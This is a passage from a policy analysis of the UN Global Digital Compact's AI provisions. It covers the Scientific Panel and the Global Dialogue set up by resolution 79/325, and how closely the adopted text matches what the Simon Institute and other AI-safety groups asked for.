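The record is less complete from July. Kleinwächter wrote that Russia objected to Rev. 3 and that Western governments criticised the AI chapter and the proposals for new institutions. Neither he nor anyone else published the objections themselves. The DNS Research Federation, in *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), complained that outsiders could not see the areas of disagreement at all until Rev. 4 leaked.

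The AI panel and the dialogue remained after this round. In the message accompanying the leaked copy, quoted in Paul's (2024) reply, Alexander listed both among the things that had been kept. The clearest change after Rev. 3 was to the financing paragraph. That paragraph was outside the range of AI paragraphs that Surasky had described as reopened, so either his list was incomplete or the co-facilitators changed the paragraph to satisfy someone who had objected to something else.

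Russia and Argentina dissociated themselves from the adopted Compact, according to CEPA, but the General Assembly still started work on the Panel and the dialogue.

### Resolution 79/325

CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* reports that Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the two bodies. Consultations began on 17 January 2025 and a first draft followed on 19 March, according to the calendar on the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page. The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August.

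The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) settled much of what the Compact had left open. The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff cannot serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. These rules make it hard for one government or company to dominate the Panel, although states still have a say over who joins through the Assembly.

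Annual reporting returned, a year after it had been dropped from Rev. 3. The Panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. The UN's climate panel, which works under a similar rule, can tell governments what a policy would probably achieve but not that they should adopt it. The report draws on existing research, so the Panel has no mandate to test models itself. Early warning did not return, but the Panel may add thematic briefs when it considers them necessary, and could use them to warn of something urgent if it chose to. Its co-chairs can also update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

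The dialogue meets every year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI is first on its list of topics, which also includes human oversight, human rights, open-source models and help for developing countries, so safety gets only part of each meeting. The co-chairs summarise each meeting. After the second one, they must also consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. Nothing else in the resolution comes closer to answering Costa Rica's question about decisions, even though Costa Rica helped to lead the talks.

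The UN secretariat has to support both bodies within existing resources, and states asked governments, companies and foundations for voluntary contributions. Donors must disclose their contributions, which is a sensible precaution because AI companies may be among them.

The resolution also limits the Panel and the dialogue to the non-military domain. In the Compact negotiations, the zero draft mentioned non-military AI safety and Rev. 2 applied the term "non-military" to efforts on trustworthy AI, but Rev. 3 left it out of the AI section. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) records that the 24 June 2025 draft of the resolution added an explicit clarification that the scope was non-military. The next draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), dated 17 July, already had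 nearly the final wording.

It is not publicly known which states wanted the limit. Some had leaned toward including military issues in April 2024, when Armenia mentioned the risks of military AI and the Holy See supported language on peace and security. The limit excludes autonomous weapons and the use of AI in military command. It is harder to apply to general-purpose models, because the same model can find security flaws for a bank or an army. The Panel can presumably assess that ability as a civilian risk, but a government that disliked the findings could argue that the subject was military.

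### The Panel and the Dialogue begin work

Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa co-chair the Panel, which must have one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern AI and now warns about its dangers. He also led the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that governments commissioned outside the UN. Ressa is a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize and has campaigned against online disinformation.

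The Panel issued a preliminary report in 2026. A fuller report would have been difficult by that summer, because the General Assembly had created the Panel less than a year earlier and then had to find and appoint its 40 members.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside the AI for Good Summit. Guterres attended the opening with the heads of ITU and UNESCO, whose organisations helped run the meeting, according to the UN transcript *Setting the Scene*. The programme included a plenary on science and shared understanding. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* notes the appointment of the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, two relatively small countries, to roles in the process. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* rates the dialogue as only partly open, because civil society groups still face barriers to taking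 part meaningfully.

The next dialogue is due in New York in 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. The General Assembly will review the Compact during the session opening that September, and may then decide whether the Panel and the dialogue continue under their present terms.

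## How the adopted AI provisions compare with what was sought

The Simon Institute made thirteen requests about the Compact, counting the principles and actions in its 2023 submission and the four points in Schmidt's summary of its 2024 response. In the adopted text, states met one, partly met four and left out eight.

| Year | Request | Result | Nearest passage in the Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
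| 2023 | Reliable interpretability tools | Absent | Transparency of AI systems, 55(d) |
| 2023 | Expertise balanced with democratic input | Partly met | Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, 56 |
| 2023 | Accountability for foundation models | Partly met | Accountability of AI systems in general, 55(d); remedies for human rights abuses, 25(b) |
| 2023 | Risk-informed development | Partly met | Risks and sustainable development, 3; risk-based approach, 50 |
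| 2023 | Scholarships and forecasting to build AI expertise | Partly met | Future directions of AI, 55(a); capacity-building, 60–63 |
| 2023 | Forum to coordinate independent auditors | Absent | "Auditable public reports", 32(b) |
| 2023 | Shared reporting of AI incidents | Absent | User reports to social media platforms, 32(d) |
| 2023 | Whistleblowing rights | Absent | None |
| 2023 | Interoperable safety standards | Met | Call on standards organisations, 58 |
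| 2024 | Distinction between narrow and advanced AI | Absent | None |
| 2024 | Red lines | Absent | None |
| 2024 | Credit for the Global South's part in the AI supply chain | Absent | Equal representation of countries, 50 |
| 2024 | Where and how states will make decisions on AI | Absent | Global Dialogue, 56(b) |

### What states accepted

The request that states granted was also one of the institute's least demanding. In paragraph 58 they call on standards organisations to work together on interoperable AI standards that uphold safety, which is close to what the institute had proposed. Most of these organisations are outside the UN and can ignore the call, and no state promised to adopt the resulting standards. The institute had also wanted the technology envoy's office to bring the parties together, but paragraph 58 gives the UN no role.

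Capacity-building takes up four paragraphs, more than any other subject in Objective 5. The institute had wanted people who could help the UN understand and forecast AI, but states mostly promised developing countries the means to build and use it: training programmes, open models, data and computing power. Paragraph 55(c) mentions the capacity to govern AI, and in 55(a) states say they will assess its future directions, but neither scholarships nor the UN Futures Lab appears. In *Interview with Maxime Stauffer* (Xiao, 2026), the institute's co-founder complained that international discussion of AI capacity-building lacks depth. Stauffer said it rarely separates what is specific to AI from ordinary internet infrastructure, and that nobody had seriously estimated the costs.

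States accepted accountability as a general aim. They promise in paragraph 55(d) to promote it for AI systems, and in 25(b) they call on technology companies to prevent human rights abuses and give victims a remedy. Neither paragraph mentions foundation models or settles the problem the institute had raised of who is liable when one causes harm.

On expertise and democracy, the Panel provides the experts and the Dialogue lets outsiders take part. The Compact does not include the citizens' assemblies, so ordinary people are represented mainly by their governments and by whichever organisations can afford to attend. The Compact links risk to sustainable development, as the institute wanted, but omits the UNDP framework and the idea of speeding up protective technologies first.

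### What is missing

Objective 3 of the Compact, which deals with technology companies and online safety, touches on some of the missing items but does not supply them. In paragraph 32(b), states call on companies to develop accountability frameworks that include "auditable public reports". An auditor could use such a report, but the companies would help to write the framework, and nothing requires them to let an independent auditor test a model. Paragraph 32(d) is about users reporting violations of a social media platform's rules. Those reports might reveal a deepfake, but other developers would not learn from them that a model had deceived its testers.

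Two other passages are close to the institute's concerns. In 42(a), states commit to data standards that prevent bias, with regular audits. In 36(c), they call on companies to build safeguards into the training of AI models, as one of several measures against hate speech, discrimination and other harmful content. Both passages address harms that were already familiar in 2024. The institute had argued that the same remedies could address these harms and the loss of human control, but states chose remedies that mostly fit the familiar harms. For example, a data audit can find that a training set under-represents women, but it reveals little about what a model would do if it controlled a power grid.

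The Compact does not distinguish between narrow and advanced AI, which matters for its provisions on open models. In paragraph 17(a), states commit to developing and spreading "safe and secure" open AI models, and in paragraph 60 they encourage wider access to open models. Anyone can download and modify such a model, which is helpful for a hospital with little money but dangerous if the model can help someone make a biological weapon. Stauffer told Xiao that models with such potential should not be open. The the phrase "safe and secure" could in principle exclude them, but the Compact has no threshold for identifying them.

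Paragraph 21(e) mentions supply chains only in terms of keeping them stable and resilient, and doesn't acknowledge the people who label data or mine minerals for the AI industry. In paragraph 50, states promise developing countries full and equal representation in AI governance, which is arguably worth more to them than an acknowledgement. But representation is worth less if nobody has the authority to make decisions, and the Compact leaves open whether anyone will.

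### What other safety-minded groups asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, wrote its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023) in March 2023, the same month it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The submission does not ask for a pause. It asks for more funding for AI safety research, spread around the world, and for every organisation involved in AI to have a system for managing risk, including whistleblower programmes and secure laboratories along the lines of the biosafety levels used for dangerous germs.

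It also calls for a UN panel of AI experts modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and a UN forum where every country can discuss any question about AI. These are recognisably the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, though both are narrower than what the Future of Life Institute wanted. Its panel would have made recommendations, and its forum could have discussed military AI, whereas paragraph 4 confines the whole Compact to the non-military domain. States left out the funding for safety research and the whistleblower programmes.

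The same organisation ran a joint exercise, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Governance for the Global Digital Compact* (2023). It involved 41 people from 25 organisations, including DeepMind, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Konrad Seifert took part for the Simon Institute. Participants submitted 224 ideas in a survey, voted and commented on the proposals, and discussed the results in a call. The proposals included an IPCC-like body, a database of AI accidents, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. One participant pointed out that the existing incident database covered only AI systems already in use, and that there was nowhere to report safety incidents during research and development.

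The Simon Institute's submission also contains much of this, including the idea of using the UN Futures Lab to monitor AI. The institute's proposals were therefore less distinctive than "maximally complementary" suggests. Participants could contribute anonymously, so it is impossible to tell which ideas were Seifert's and which he got from the exercise.

Of the 34 survey responses from these organisations, 18 (52.9%) came from people who had not been aware of the Compact process, and the same number did not plan to make their own submission. Some said they had no staff to spare for UN consultations and could not tell whether a submission would have any effect. States therefore faced no large campaign for the safety measures they left out of the Compact.

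Other proposals from safety-minded groups were separate from the Compact. *Advice to UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, went to the panel whose 2019 report helped lead to the Compact. It offered options for forecasting AI's development and filling gaps in international governance.

In August 2024, while states were arguing over Rev. 3, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) published a paper with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative on how to assess AI's risks scientifically. It recommended that the UN produce broad reports every few years with governments closely involved, as the IPCC does, because governments are more likely to accept findings they helped to produce. It also recommended that a separate international body report every year, only on the risks of advanced AI. The paper warned that a purely scientific process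 under the UN could dilute the material on risk and still fail to gain governments' support.

Paragraph 56(a) was vague enough to allow either kind of UN process. The Panel that states set up in 2025 is closer to the kind the paper warned about, since it consists of independent experts who cover AI in general. However, the General Assembly's role in appointing them gives governments some stake in it. The International AI Safety Report already does much of the work the paper proposed for a separate body. Bengio has a role in both the Panel and the Report, which may help keep advanced AI on the Panel's agenda.

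*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), is more ambitious because it proposes a treaty. In a framework convention, states first accept general duties and a decision-making procedure, then negotiate detailed protocols, as they did with the climate treaties. Such a convention could fill the gap in decision-making that the Simon Institute had complained about, but states could not have created one by editing a non-binding text.

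### Whether the institute changed the text

The best public evidence of influence would be wording that appeared after the institute asked for it, matched the request, and had not already come from a state or a UN body. Nothing in the adopted AI provisions clearly meets all three conditions.

The Simon Institute did not ask for the Panel or the Dialogue, the Compact's main achievements on AI, in 2023. Its submission mentions a "UN AI Experts Board", but only as something that citizens' assemblies could supplement. The Future of Life Institute has a better claim to credit for them because it requested both. However, it took the idea of a multi-stakeholder body on AI cooperation from the UN's 2020 roadmap, which was published before the Simon Institute existed.

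Paragraph 58, on standards, is the best candidate for a provision that the Simon Institute influenced, because it came after the 2023 submission and closely matches it. But participants in the Future of Life Institute's consultation had also called for interoperable frameworks. In March 2024, less than two weeks before the zero draft, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that encouraged internationally interoperable standards. The co-facilitators could therefore have taken the idea from other sources.

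That resolution also shows why matching wording is weak evidence of influence. In April, Global Partners Digital (2024) urged the co-facilitators to reflect the resolution in the Compact's human rights provisions. Paragraph 8(i) of the adopted text borrows its list of stages in the life of an AI system, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning", which was not in the zero draft's principles. The simpler explanation for this addition is that diplomats reused language their governments had agreed to a few months before, though Global Partners Digital could point to it as a success.

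Other additions seem to be weaker evidence of the institute's influence than they first appear. By Rev. 2, the co-facilitators had added "anticipating" and "new and emerging risks" to the principle on adapting to new technology. This fits the institute's interest in forecasting, but the second paragraph of the zero draft already contained a commitment to "anticipate and mitigate risks". Human oversight of AI, another later addition, was a principle in UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which the Compact cites. The passage in 36(c) about safeguards in model training, also added after the zero draft, concerns harmful content, though it sounds a little like alignment. Neither the 2023 submission nor Schmidt's summary contains a request for it.

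None of the four points in that summary appears in the adopted text. Some of the language closest to the institute's earlier requests became weaker after it commented. The co-facilitators dropped "explainable" from the principle on trustworthy AI in Rev. 1, less than three weeks after Schmidt posted his summary, and Rev. 3 no longer included the commitment to support safety standards. It is hard to see where the institute had much influence over the final wording.

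This test can miss influence. The institute might have persuaded a delegation to defend a sentence that others wanted to delete, and the sentence would look the same in every draft. According to Digital Watch, the institute also responded to later drafts, and those responses may have included requests that states accepted. But for the institute's known requests, the public texts give no good reason to credit it with any particular provision.

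### A foundation or a weak agreement

Supporters of the Compact mostly praise its reach. Partnership on AI's *The UN and Global AI Governance* quotes Guterres calling it the "first truly universal agreement" on governing AI internationally. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, made a similar case in The Asset, writing that 118 countries had belonged to no framework for governing AI. Both had been rapporteurs of the Secretary-General's advisory body, and they were pleased that states had taken up several of its recommendations. Although they were partly judging their own work, their point about the excluded countries stands.

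Stauffer called the Compact a milestone for much the same reason. He contrasted it with Britain's AI safety summits and the work of the G7 and the OECD, which he said were driven largely by the Global North. The interview came out in March 2026, but he seems to have given it in the second half of 2025, because he described the Compact as a product of "last year" and the decision to create the Panel as recent. He also described the Dialogue as a forum for negotiating universal norms, but in paragraph 56(b) states agreed only to hold a dialogue alongside existing meetings.

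The new forum has attracted at least some people who work on advanced AI. CFG, a think tank with a programme on advanced AI, described the Dialogue in its *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* as a "unique universal forum" for decisions that few people currently get to debate internationally.

According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact*, the text became vaguer as negotiators sought consensus, and the AI provisions did become vaguer over successive drafts. Hendrix (2024), in *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact*, reports the researcher Alison Gillwald's view that commitments on equity and redress had weakened during the talks.

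Stauffer also gave many of the reasons for thinking the Compact is too weak. He told Xiao that the world needs a global safety and verification regime, because AI poses a real risk of loss of control and no reliable system ensures that developers follow safety protocols. He also doubted the UN's capacity, saying that only about 2% of its publications concern science and technology.

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on it. If states agreed to limit the computing power used to train a model, for example, each would want a way to check the others' data centres without exposing commercial or military secrets. The Compact contains no such limit. An inspector would have trouble establishing that a government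 had failed to "promote transparency", so better verification technology alone would do little to strengthen the existing commitments.

Several groups still wanted stronger measures when the first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. On the opening day, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy hosted the launch of a report proposing a separate compact on extreme AI risks (GCSP, *The essential convergence*, 2026). Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, called for an international AI agency and thought the Geneva meetings could begin to build one. ICT4Peace (2026) proposed binding rules for loss of control and for the misuse of advanced AI in biological, cyber or military attacks, which would apply only to systems above a threshold of computing power and capability. This proposal is close to the distinction and the red lines that the Simon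 Institute had wanted two years earlier.

Defenders of the Compact can reply that an annex to a General Assembly resolution would never have been binding. ICT4Peace also argues that no binding regime will attract broad support unless it also gives countries access to AI. On that view, the paragraphs on capacity-building may help make a later safety agreement possible.

This is a fair answer to the complaint that the Compact has no enforceable limits, but it does not explain why so many voluntary measures are missing. ICT4Peace puts common formats for reporting incidents in the voluntary part of its scheme, and the Simon Institute had wanted states and companies to adopt interoperable standards for such reports. States called on companies for auditable reports in paragraph 32(b), and they could have called for incident reports in the same way without binding anyone.
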